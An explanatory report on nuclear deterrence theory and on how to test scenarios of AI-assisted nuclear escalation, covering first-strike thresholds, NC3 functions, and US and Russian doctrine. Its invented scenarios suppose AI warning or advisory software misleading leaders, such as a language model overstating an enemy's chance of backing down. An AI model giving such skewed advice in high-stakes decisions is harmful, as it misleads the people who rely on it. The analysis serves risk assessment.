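# Nuclear Doctrine, Counterforce and Escalation: How to Judge Scenarios of AI-Driven Nuclear Catastrophe

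## Deterrence, counterforce and crisis stability

A state's nuclear doctrine is its view of what its nuclear weapons are for, including what it would aim them at, when it would fire them and who would give the order. Nine states have such weapons. Armed forces increasingly use software to read sensor data, track targets and prepare plans, and many accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) include a nuclear war that software helped to start while people still gave the order. Whether such an account is plausible depends partly on the software and partly on the strategic situation. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, American analysts worked out most of the ideas used to describe that situation. Several of these analysts worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force.

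### Retaliation and its targets

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the enemy expect to end up worse off for it. Nuclear-armed states do this mostly by threatening to retaliate, and the threat depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Suppose a country keeps two hundred bombers on three airfields that its enemy has mapped. It could devastate the enemy by striking first but could barely retaliate if the enemy struck first, so in a crisis both governments have a reason to strike quickly. The country lacks a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea, missiles on moving trucks and silos under thick concrete are all meant to provide one.

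In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the balance between two sides is stable only when neither can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. On his account, it is not enough that each side can obliterate the other.

Countervalue targeting aims at cities, industry and population, while counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's nuclear weapons, their bases and their command system. Schelling argued that countervalue targeting is the more stable policy, although most people's first reaction is that counterforce must be more humane and therefore safer. The owner of a weapon that can only kill civilians has no reason to strike first, because firing it does nothing to stop the retaliation. But a weapon built to find and destroy missiles loses most of its value once those missiles have been launched, so its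 owner is under pressure to use it early. Schelling compared deterrence based on countervalue weapons to an exchange of hostages in which each side holds the other's population without having to move anyone. He also concluded that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, in case the Soviet Union learned to detect American ones first, but should hope that neither side succeeded.

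The amount of retaliation needed to deter an attack is partly a matter of convention. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction), recount that planners thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, based on blast damage without fire. Later estimates that included fire put the number needed to kill a fifth of the population at about 70 for the Soviet Union and 40 for the United States. A first strike that fails to destroy a few dozen large warheads may therefore achieve very little.

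### Why a state might want counterforce anyway

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy can do, either by destroying its weapons before it uses them (counterforce) or by intercepting them in flight (missile defence). Glaser and Fetter, writing about American strategy towards China, give several reasons for wanting this capability. The most obvious is that deterrence may fail, and a state that can limit damage would then lose fewer cities. Such a state may also deter attacks on its own territory more convincingly and bargain harder in a crisis.

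The United States has also promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, if necessary with nuclear weapons, which strategists call extended deterrence. The promise is hard to believe if keeping it would mean losing American cities. It becomes easier to believe if American forces could first destroy most of what the enemy would fire back. McNamara tried this approach in 1962 with his "no cities" policy, which made enemy military forces the primary targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, officials hoped the policy would persuade Soviet leaders that even a conventional attack on Western Europe might bring a nuclear reply. Allies who trust the promise also have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

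The enemy sees the same capability and cannot know that its owner means to use it only as a last resort. Glaser and Fetter expected an American damage-limitation strategy to push both the United States and China towards acting quickly in a crisis. They also expected it to raise the risk of accidental and unauthorised launches, and of early, limited nuclear use by China if it feared losing its forces. They judged the benefits small by comparison and recommended that the United States give up the effort. Green and Long argued in a letter to the editors that damage limitation was far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter allowed and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. Much of the technical disagreement is over whether surveillance can track mobile missiles, one of the tasks for which armed forces might want AI.

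### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war is near. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, is the classic account of how it breaks down. In its example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to, and each extra layer of suspicion seems to give both more reason to fire.

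Schelling asked whether this spiral could catch people who calculate correctly, and his first answer was that it could not, at least not gradually. In his game, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, hidden motives or a mistake. If that probability is 0.2 on each side, restraint is still worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back, and because both can see this, they have nothing further to fear. Once one side's probability passes 0.5, the other does better to attack, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too. Fear of the other side's fear therefore does not gradually add to the danger. Both sides hold back unless the original danger is large enough to start a war by itself.

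The spiral does appear if fear changes the probability that a side will fire by mistake. Schelling proposed that the warning system plays the role between states that nerves play in the house. A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and for a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will require less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm and therefore more dangerous to its enemy, which then has a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Both governments end up in more danger, even though each acted reasonably.

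Both sides would gain from an agreement to wait longer before launching. Schelling thought it would be very hard to enforce, because no inspector can see how long the people in charge will wait to be sure. He put more hope in forces that could safely wait. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for an Air Force magazine, he asked for strategic forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. The opposite policy is launch on warning, or firing after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. It appeals most to a state that doubts its missiles would survive.

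### The first-strike threshold

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, gave a formula for how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking first looked better than waiting. He called this probability the "critical risk". The rest of this report uses the term "first-strike threshold".

In its simplest form the model needs three quantities. L1 is the loss a state expects if it strikes first and takes whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. L2 is the loss it expects if the enemy strikes first. The third, p, is its estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack. Striking first costs L1 for certain. Waiting costs L2 if the enemy attacks and nothing if it does not, so on average it costs p × L2. Striking first therefore looks better when

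p × L2 > L1, that is, when p > L1/L2.

If L1 = 80 and L2 = 100, in any unit of harm, the threshold is 0.8, so striking first makes sense on these terms only if leaders think an enemy attack is at least 80% likely. Suppose the state then acquires better counterforce weapons, or better means of finding targets, so that it expects less retaliation and L1 falls to 30. The threshold falls to 0.3. Leaders who think an attack is 50% likely would now have reason to strike first, which they would not have had before, even though the enemy's intentions have not changed.

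Ellsberg's own version is a little more general, because it allows for a loss, L0, that a state expects even if nobody launches a nuclear attack, for instance because it is losing a conventional war. The threshold then becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). The figures below are invented to show how the parts interact.

| Situation | L1 | L2 | L0 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first saves nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
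| Striking first saves a little | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Better counterforce | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Striking first saves a little, conventional war going badly | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Better counterforce, conventional war going badly | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0.125 |

In the first row, even a leader who is certain that an attack is coming does no worse by waiting than by striking. Ellsberg wanted American policy to put the Soviet Union in this position, mainly by making American forces hard to destroy without making them better at destroying Soviet ones. The last two rows show that losing a war reduces stability only a little when the enemy's forces are safe, but a good deal when they are vulnerable.

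Each side has its own threshold, and one side's weapons purchases move both. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to station American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added little to American retaliation, since a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them on the ground. But they would have made an American first strike more effective, leaving the Soviet Union worse off if it waited for one. Both thresholds would therefore have fallen, and Soviet leaders would have raised their estimate of p because the United States had more to gain by going first. Ellsberg suggested that this mutual effect matters most when both thresholds are already low.

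Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared how much a side would lose by striking first with how much it would lose by waiting, given the American and Soviet forces of the time. They found no undue instability, and concluded that reductions alone would not necessarily improve stability and might even worsen it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more than the totals. Missile defence also affects stability, since a defence that would let many missiles through in a full attack may be able to handle those that survive a first strike. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought that both superpowers could have limited defences against an accidental launch or a third country's missiles without upsetting stability, but the first phase of the American deployment then under discussion seemed to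 them to exceed that level.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that leaders can negotiate, concede, pull forces back or telephone the other side instead of striking or waiting. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that remain completely stable even though each side has an advantage in striking first, and set out four general conditions that ensure this stability. A first-strike advantage is therefore not enough to cause a war. It becomes dangerous when leaders also think war is almost unavoidable, because they then see only a choice between striking first and being struck first.

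The model also treats the losses as known. No government has ever carried out a disarming strike against a nuclear-armed enemy, so a leader whose planners promise L1 = 30 has reason to doubt that figure. If the leader gives the plan a 40 per cent chance of failing, with a loss of 80 if it fails, the expected loss is 50 and the threshold rises back to 0.5. A cautious leader might set it higher still, because failure would be irreversible.

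The formula also leaves out moral restraint. Some leaders would refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of a probability, whatever the formula implied, and many scholars believe that a nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is unacceptable, has developed since 1945. Both make leaders less willing to fire than L1/L2 suggests. Ellsberg claimed only that his scheme was "a machine for asking useful questions". The threshold is best used to compare situations, and is a poor guide to what a particular government would do at a given moment.

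### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The threshold also describes only nuclear wars that begin with a calculated decision. Ellsberg noted that an attack might instead come from impulse, poor coordination or a subordinate acting without orders. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) includes this possibility in its classification of crises. It argues that crises differ in how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and in how far the leaders involved can control escalation. A crisis with weak incentives for first use can still be dangerous if leaders have little control over escalation.

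Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage or avoid a loss, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. A nuclear first strike by leaders who believe that p has passed their threshold would be deliberate, even if they were wrong about p.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee how its enemy will interpret the act. The best-known conventional example is Korea in 1950, when United Nations forces pushed north without expecting China to enter the war. Historians long thought that the advance towards the Chinese border provoked Beijing, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the decisive line was the 38th parallel, well to the south. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because a government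 cannot be deterred from crossing a line it does not know exists. Entanglement, the sharing of bases, satellites, missiles or communications by nuclear and conventional forces, creates many more of these unseen lines. For example, a state may see a raid on its radar station as the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a navigation error, a mechanical fault or an unauthorised shot. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin sustained bombing of British cities.

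Wars of this last kind have less support in the historical record than their prominence in public discussion suggests. *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which a malfunction leads directly to war, but a weaker one to scenarios in which a malfunction or a misread act changes what leaders believe and the leaders then authorise the war themselves.

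### Where decision support enters

Leaders in a nuclear crisis get their information through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links by which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, command posts, the rules for confirming an order, and the radio systems that carry it to a submarine. Decision support is software that gathers or sorts information, makes predictions or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. It might merge radar and satellite tracks into one picture, look for missile launchers in photographs, or draft a list of options with estimated results. Human control, or "human in the loop", is the commitment that a person, not a machine, decides on nuclear use. Decision support is compatible with this commitment, but automation bias, the tendency to accept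 a machine's output without adequate checking, may make the person's role smaller than it looks.

In the threshold model, such software can act in two places, one of which is the estimate of p. A warning system that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack raises p, as does an intelligence tool that misclassifies a routine exercise as preparation for war. Software that correctly identifies the satellite launch lowers p, and may do so sooner than a tired officer would. In terms of Schelling's warning system, better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. He cautioned that not all improvements in warning are stabilising, since some would lead governments to accept more false alarms.

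AI can also change the expected losses. Software that finds an enemy's hidden missiles lowers L1, and therefore the threshold, for the side that has it. Software that helps a state hide its own missiles raises the loss an enemy must expect from striking first, and so raises the enemy's threshold. Leaders act on the losses they expect, and those expectations can change even when the forces do not. A planning tool that overstates how many launchers a strike would destroy lowers the threshold, as a better missile would, while one that accurately estimates how many would survive can raise it. A government that comes to believe its rival can track its submarines also has reason to expect an attack, whether or not the tracking works.

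The two effects combine. Suppose a faulty warning display leads a government to estimate p at 0.4 when the true figure is close to zero. If the government's threshold is 0.8, the error is alarming but doesn't make a first strike look like the better choice, as it would if the threshold were 0.3.

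## Stating a scenario and finding where AI enters the decision

The claim that AI will start a nuclear war is too vague to test, because almost no fact about warning systems or presidential procedures would count against it. An assessor can make it testable by specifying which state fires, what function the AI performs, what error or other effect it produces, who acts on that effect, and how that act leads to nuclear use.

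Take a loose version, in which a computer glitch convinces Washington that Russian missiles are coming and the United States fires back. In the stricter form it might read like this:

- State: the United States, during a crisis with Russia over the Baltic.
- AI function: software that combines satellite and radar data for missile-warning officers.
- Error: the software classifies a harmless heat source as several missile launches, with high confidence.
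- Person who acts: the officers on duty, who accept the classification and report an attack.
- Step to nuclear use: the president, believing that warheads will land within minutes, orders a launch before other sensors have settled the question.

The assessor can now check each line against evidence. Does the United States use such software at that point, and how often does it make this error? Would the officers accept the output without waiting for data from a second kind of sensor? Would a president fire before anything had landed? If the answer to any of these is a firm "no," the scenario fails as stated. The assessor should also ask whether older software would have made the same mistake. AI adds to the danger only if it errs more often than older software, or if people find its errors harder to catch.

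A detailed scenario is always less likely than the broad fear behind it, because it describes only one of many ways the feared outcome could happen. Refuting it therefore does not rule out the others. It helps to change one detail at a time, such as which state is involved or whether an officer waits, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

The form also works for claims that AI would prevent a war. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that software could find unusual patterns in sensor readings that reveal a warning came from faulty equipment, which has caused several nuclear false alarms. To complete that scenario, an assessor would have to show that the officers would believe the software and drop the alarm.

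### The four scenarios

Four scenarios cover the main ways decision support might contribute to a nuclear war while people still give the order. The versions below are invented, and later sections test each type.

| Scenario | State that fires | AI function | Error or effect | Person who acts | Step to nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | United States | Missile warning | Reports launches that have not happened | Warning officers report an attack | The president launches on warning |
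| Feared disarming strike | China | American tracking of mobile missiles and submarines | Chinese leaders doubt that their forces would survive | Chinese commanders raise the alert level | In a later crisis, leaders fire first |
| Conventional war that threatens nuclear forces | Russia | NATO target selection | Proposes a radar that also serves Russia's nuclear forces | A NATO commander approves the strike | Russian leaders see an attack on their deterrent and use a nuclear weapon |
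| Bad advice | United States | A language model that compares options | Overstates the chance that the enemy will back down | An adviser recommends a limited nuclear strike | The president orders it |

The software is wrong in the false-alarm and bad-advice scenarios, but in the other two it may work as its designers intended. A tracking system that finds every Chinese launcher would pass any accuracy test and still frighten Beijing, and NATO's software may correctly predict that destroying the radar would help win the conventional war. Better testing before deployment would therefore do little to prevent those two scenarios. They also involve two states, so the assessor has to say which one owns the software and which one fires.

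### Why automatic launch is a different claim

A machine does not give the order in any of these scenarios. The claim that a state will let software fire its weapons leaves out the human decision, so it needs different evidence. The assessor would need to know whether a government wants such a system or has built one, as the Soviet Union did with the partly automated Perimeter. How officers and leaders treat a computer's output would hardly matter.

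American policy discourages automatic launch. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command, cites a policy statement that Congress included in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts automated launch authority among the gravest risks but thinks it is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried about errors that spread through linked systems and leaders who do not realise that AI has shaped what they believe.

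A government's promise to keep a person in charge is some evidence against automatic launch but almost none against the four scenarios. Automatic launch can still play a part in them if one state believes that its enemy has adopted it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop in Washington attended by about 30 specialists from government, research institutes and universities. They worried that states might assume the worst about an enemy and wrongly conclude that it had connected its launchers to its early-warning system.

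### The five functions of nuclear command

In American doctrine, according to Shanahan, the president's command and control through NC3 has five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The "AI function" line of a scenario should name one of these functions, or a system outside nuclear command whose output reaches one of them.

A scenario should also name the kind of software involved. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote. Most of it always gives the same output for the same input, so testers can predict its behavior. Machine learning finds patterns in training data and may fail on events unlike those it learned from, which include most of the important events in nuclear matters. Generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text or images and can state falsehoods fluently. The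 Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning. It is unclear whether the United States is considering generative AI.

**Force management** is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Older software keeps the records and schedules, while machine learning can predict which component is about to fail. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list predictive maintenance and operator training among the present uses of AI in NC3, but name no nuclear system that relies on them. The workshop participants agreed that AI carries little risk here and could make weapons safer. Some also thought training and simulation were well suited to language models, whose limits in this work nobody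 has studied well. A scenario that begins in force management needs a long chain of further failures to reach a launch.

**Planning** means writing and revising the plans for nuclear use. The United States keeps a library of prepared strike options, which planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command in charge of its nuclear forces, can adapt during a crisis. Computers have helped match weapons to targets since the Cold War. Newer software could draft more options in less time and estimate how an enemy would respond to each. The workshop participants put planning and targeting among the higher-risk uses. Good plans depend on large amounts of data about both sides' forces, geography and likely threats, and participants wanted that data to come from observation rather than theory. No observational data exist for some of the questions planners would most like answered, such as how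 a nuclear-armed enemy behaves after a limited nuclear strike. The Pentagon is adopting AI for military planning in general, but it is not publicly known whether nuclear planners use it to write strike options.

**Situation monitoring** is the collection, assessment and distribution of information about forces, possible targets and world events. It includes missile warning, where automation is oldest. Hays traces this automation to SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System then filtered cluttered radar returns automatically, and by the 1970s the Defense Support Program's satellites were automatically recognising missile plumes by their infrared signatures. Present warning systems still use rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result.

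Newer software has already entered the surrounding systems. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack. The data was previously held in separate systems, and combining it lets NORAD's operators assess threats faster. Agahi records that in 2024 Northrop Grumman, an arms manufacturer, was still developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force. That software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify whether it was a missile, and so reduce false tracks.

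The most recent public plan would use AI even earlier in the process. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose AI that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The system, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should attach a confidence score to each alert, explain its reasoning and send its output directly to other machines. It should also support work in which an analyst takes part, a person only supervises, or everything runs automatically. The fully automatic option deserves an assessor's attention, but the plan is weak evidence about nuclear warning. It was a request for proposals, with a deadline of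 24 September, and the office presented the system as a tool for space and missile threats generally. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects it with wartime missile defence, where operators must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors.

**Decision-making** covers the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order. Older technology mostly connects people at this stage, through secure networks that link the president, the defence secretary, senior officers and STRATCOM in a series of scripted conferences. Hays suggests that AI could model how a conflict might escalate, simulate the enemy's reactions and identify options that advisers had missed. It might also clarify warning data sooner, leaving more time to confer. Workshop participants also thought that a quick analysis may instead encourage a quick decision. According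 to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus Power for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". The contract is real, but the magazine largely infers the link between such products and the nuclear arsenal. Rhombus's system reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know what the system predicted and how often a simple guess would have been right. Company officials, who have a product to sell, also claim to have calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by determining that what looked like nuclear preparation at Pakistani bases was something else. If that is true, AI made the crisis safer.

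**Force direction** means carrying out decisions, including decisions to stop. The Pentagon's command centre turns a president's order into a short encrypted message and sends it to the forces by several radio and satellite routes. Two authorised people must act together before a weapon can fire, and some equipment, such as the coded locks on warheads, is designed to slow the process. AI could route messages around jamming, verify who sent them and detect intruders in the network. Scharre and Depp (2026) identify NC3 cybersecurity as a part of nuclear operations where work on AI has continued. Automatic launch, if any state adopted it, would also belong to this function.

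### What officials say, and what remains secret

American officials now talk more openly about AI. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, only new technology for displaying information and analysing data. In 2024 STRATCOM said it was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He saw opportunities to move towards adopting them in "the nuclear systems architecture", and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. Mishra and Reiner take this as a sign that integration is gaining momentum.

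Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been less specific about NC3. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems as separate items among the Pentagon's current tasks, so the remark does not show that the AI is going into NC3. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that in another speech that month, Correll warned that adversaries could use AI to improve cyberattacks or speed up their targeting, leaving less time for decisions and raising the risk of escalation.

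STRATCOM is interested in nuclear AI, but the Pentagon as a whole has not made it a priority. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and pointed to the use of AI in that year's campaign against Iran. One reason for the delay is that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI. Another is that people in NC3 are unwilling to take risks, according to workshop participants with government experience. Both obstacles are weaker in ordinary military intelligence, so in the near term AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision from outside NC3 than from within it.

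Shanahan calls this indirect route "all but certain". His examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find objects in surveillance imagery, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. An analyst might use such a model to summarise intelligence, and the summary might then reach a nuclear briefing with no label showing its source. A scenario of this kind has to trace how the AI's output reaches the decision, which takes more work than imagining a faulty program in the president's command centre.

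Specialists appear to contradict one another about whether AI is already in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Yet participants in the February workshop understood AI to be present already, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, because the workshop included rule-based software that has been in service for decades. Shanahan's claim about intentions is still hard to reconcile with Cotton's remark about the nuclear systems architecture. The safest reading is that old automation is in use, machine learning is used in systems that feed nuclear warning or are close to it, and officials hope to go further but have not announced where.

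The public record is much thinner for the other nuclear states. Russia inherited Perimeter, and the former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discuss why Moscow might see a need for an automated chain of command that Washington does not have. Their discussion is about motive and doesn't establish whether Russia has added machine learning to the system. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear use, which leaves open what software may do beforehand. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Shanahan adds that nuclear command is even less clearly separated from other military networks in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States, so an outsider may be unable to tell which of the two a given program belongs to. Israel uses an AI system called Gospel to process battlefield data and recommend tactics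 in conventional warfare, which is not evidence about its nuclear forces. An outside assessor can do little more than speculate about AI in the nuclear command of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Even for the United States, the public evidence on AI concerns only a handful of the programmes in the NC3 network, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at more than 200. Before a system may serve in NC3, officials must certify that it will perform exactly as intended, even under attack, and the instructions for certification are classified. Hays also warns that the military is fielding networks of many small satellites that may contribute to nuclear warning although nobody has certified them for it. An assessor therefore cannot conclude from a lack of public evidence that a function is free of AI, and should not assume the worst either. Where public evidence is missing, the second line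 of the scenario should begin with "if", and the assessor should estimate separately how likely it is that the state uses such software at all.

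## Reading a state's doctrine: what would make it fire and how long its leaders have

Whether a scenario ends in nuclear use depends on what a state has prepared its forces and leaders to do. A false report of incoming missiles puts far less pressure on a government whose submarines could retaliate a week later than on one whose missiles sit in silos that its enemy has mapped. An assessor can learn much of this from public documents if they consider them together with the state's actual forces.

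### What to look for

The first thing to check in a state's doctrine is when its government says it might use nuclear weapons. Some governments list the conditions, some promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and others are deliberately vague. The second is what the state plans to target, because counterforce plans give leaders a reason to act quickly that countervalue plans do not.

The assessor also needs to know whether the state has a second-strike capability. If it does, a leader who doubts a warning can wait to see whether any warheads explode. The rules on who may order a launch determine how many people a software error would have to mislead before it could cause one.

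A state can easily make declarations on all these points that don't reflect its plans. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first, yet East German military records that came to light after 1990 described Warsaw Pact exercises with early and heavy nuclear use. Exercises, alert levels and weapons purchases cost money and are harder to fake, so they should usually outweigh a declaration that conflicts with them. But they are ambiguous too. For example, a missile silo looks the same in satellite images whether the state plans to fire first or only to retaliate.

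### The United States

The United States has planned strikes on enemy nuclear forces since early in the Cold War, though for years its plans combined them with the destruction of cities. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which the Eisenhower administration approved in December 1960, merged the target lists of the Air Force and the Navy. Carried out in full, it would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. It offered no practical way to spare China if China stayed out of the war.

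McNamara's Pentagon divided the plan into options, but each was still enormous. In January 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger announced that he also wanted small options, which would use a few weapons against selected military targets. A president facing a limited Soviet attack would then have a choice besides doing nothing or destroying the Soviet Union. Critics replied that small options would make a nuclear war easier to start, and the debate continues.

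Both ideas remain in current US planning. Congress requires the Pentagon to report whenever a president changes the strategy for using nuclear weapons (Soofer and Costlow, 2022, *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*). The latest report, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), summarises classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued that April (Mount and Kristensen, 2024, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*). Under this guidance, the Pentagon must keep counterforce capabilities and may not rely on countervalue targeting. It must also be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and every plan for responding to a limited attack must include a way to keep the war from growing.

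The United States' declared conditions for using nuclear weapons are loose. It would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", but it has not promised to wait for a nuclear attack and leaves open a nuclear response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks.

Planners have also grown less sure that they have enough weapons. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours disarmament, points out that the Obama administration called the forces allowed by treaty "more than adequate" in a 2013 report, but by 2024 officials thought an increase might become necessary.

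The Trump administration is now reviewing this strategy. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Correll of STRATCOM previewed the results at a conference near Omaha. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that they want more limited options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. NBC News reported that the review would also put less weight on damage limitation. American governments have traditionally refused to accept that China could always retaliate, but Colby came close to accepting it.

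These changes may have opposite effects on the risk of nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues, as Glaser and Fetter did, that damage limitation gives rivals a reason to launch early, so dropping it would reduce some risks. But the group expects additional tactical weapons to make nuclear war more likely.

Colby and Correll said that declaratory policy would stay the same, so an assessor who read only declarations would miss the change. Congress has funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. If those plans go ahead, Moscow and Beijing will see forces suited to damage limitation whatever the review recommends. The Pentagon had published no result from the review by late November, when two Democratic senators were still asking for a classified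 briefing, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

The president alone may order nuclear use. Advisers can join the discussion but have no vote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that the armed forces must carry out any legal order to launch. An officer could refuse an order as illegal, but would have very little time to decide that it was. In the false-alarm scenario, then, only the president has to believe the faulty warning at the final step, and a sceptical president could stop the launch.

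American land-based missiles are on alert every day, and some of the ballistic-missile submarines are always at sea. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean, which limits the harm from an accidental launch but does not prevent a mistaken order. The president can launch the land-based missiles on warning of an attack, an option American officials call "launch under attack".

### Russia

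Russia has published a more specific list of conditions than the United States. President Putin approved the current one on 19 November 2024, and the translation in the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) gives five events that would make nuclear use possible:

- Russia receives reliable information that someone has launched ballistic missiles at its territory or its allies.
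- An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
- An enemy strikes government or military sites whose loss would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces.
- A conventional attack on Russia or Belarus gravely threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- Russia receives reliable information that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons has taken place and that they have crossed its border.

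The first and last conditions matter most for a false alarm, because both depend on sensor data. Neither requires an explosion or even evidence that the weapons are nuclear. The third matters for the scenario in which NATO bombs a radar that also serves Russia's nuclear forces.

The 2020 version allowed nuclear use in a conventional war only if an attack threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new wording lowers that threshold, but analysts disagree about how much this changes. Harvard's Belfer Center said the conditions had expanded, with few surprises for anyone who had followed Russian statements since 2022. The Polish research institute PISM, in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, read the revision mainly as an attempt to frighten NATO states out of supporting Ukraine, and did not think it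 made nuclear use in that war more likely. The Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow presents the policy as stabilising, arguing that an enemy sure of Russian retaliation should avoid acting rashly out of a mistaken fear that Russia is about to fire.

Events favour the Polish reading. In the week that Putin signed the document, Ukraine hit Russia's Bryansk region with American-made ballistic missiles. The attack met the first condition on the list, taken literally, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The conditions are best treated as permissions that Russian leaders have given themselves. The document also makes unpredictability a principle of Russian deterrence and leaves the decision to the president, so a scenario in which one of these events automatically leads to a launch is based on a misreading.

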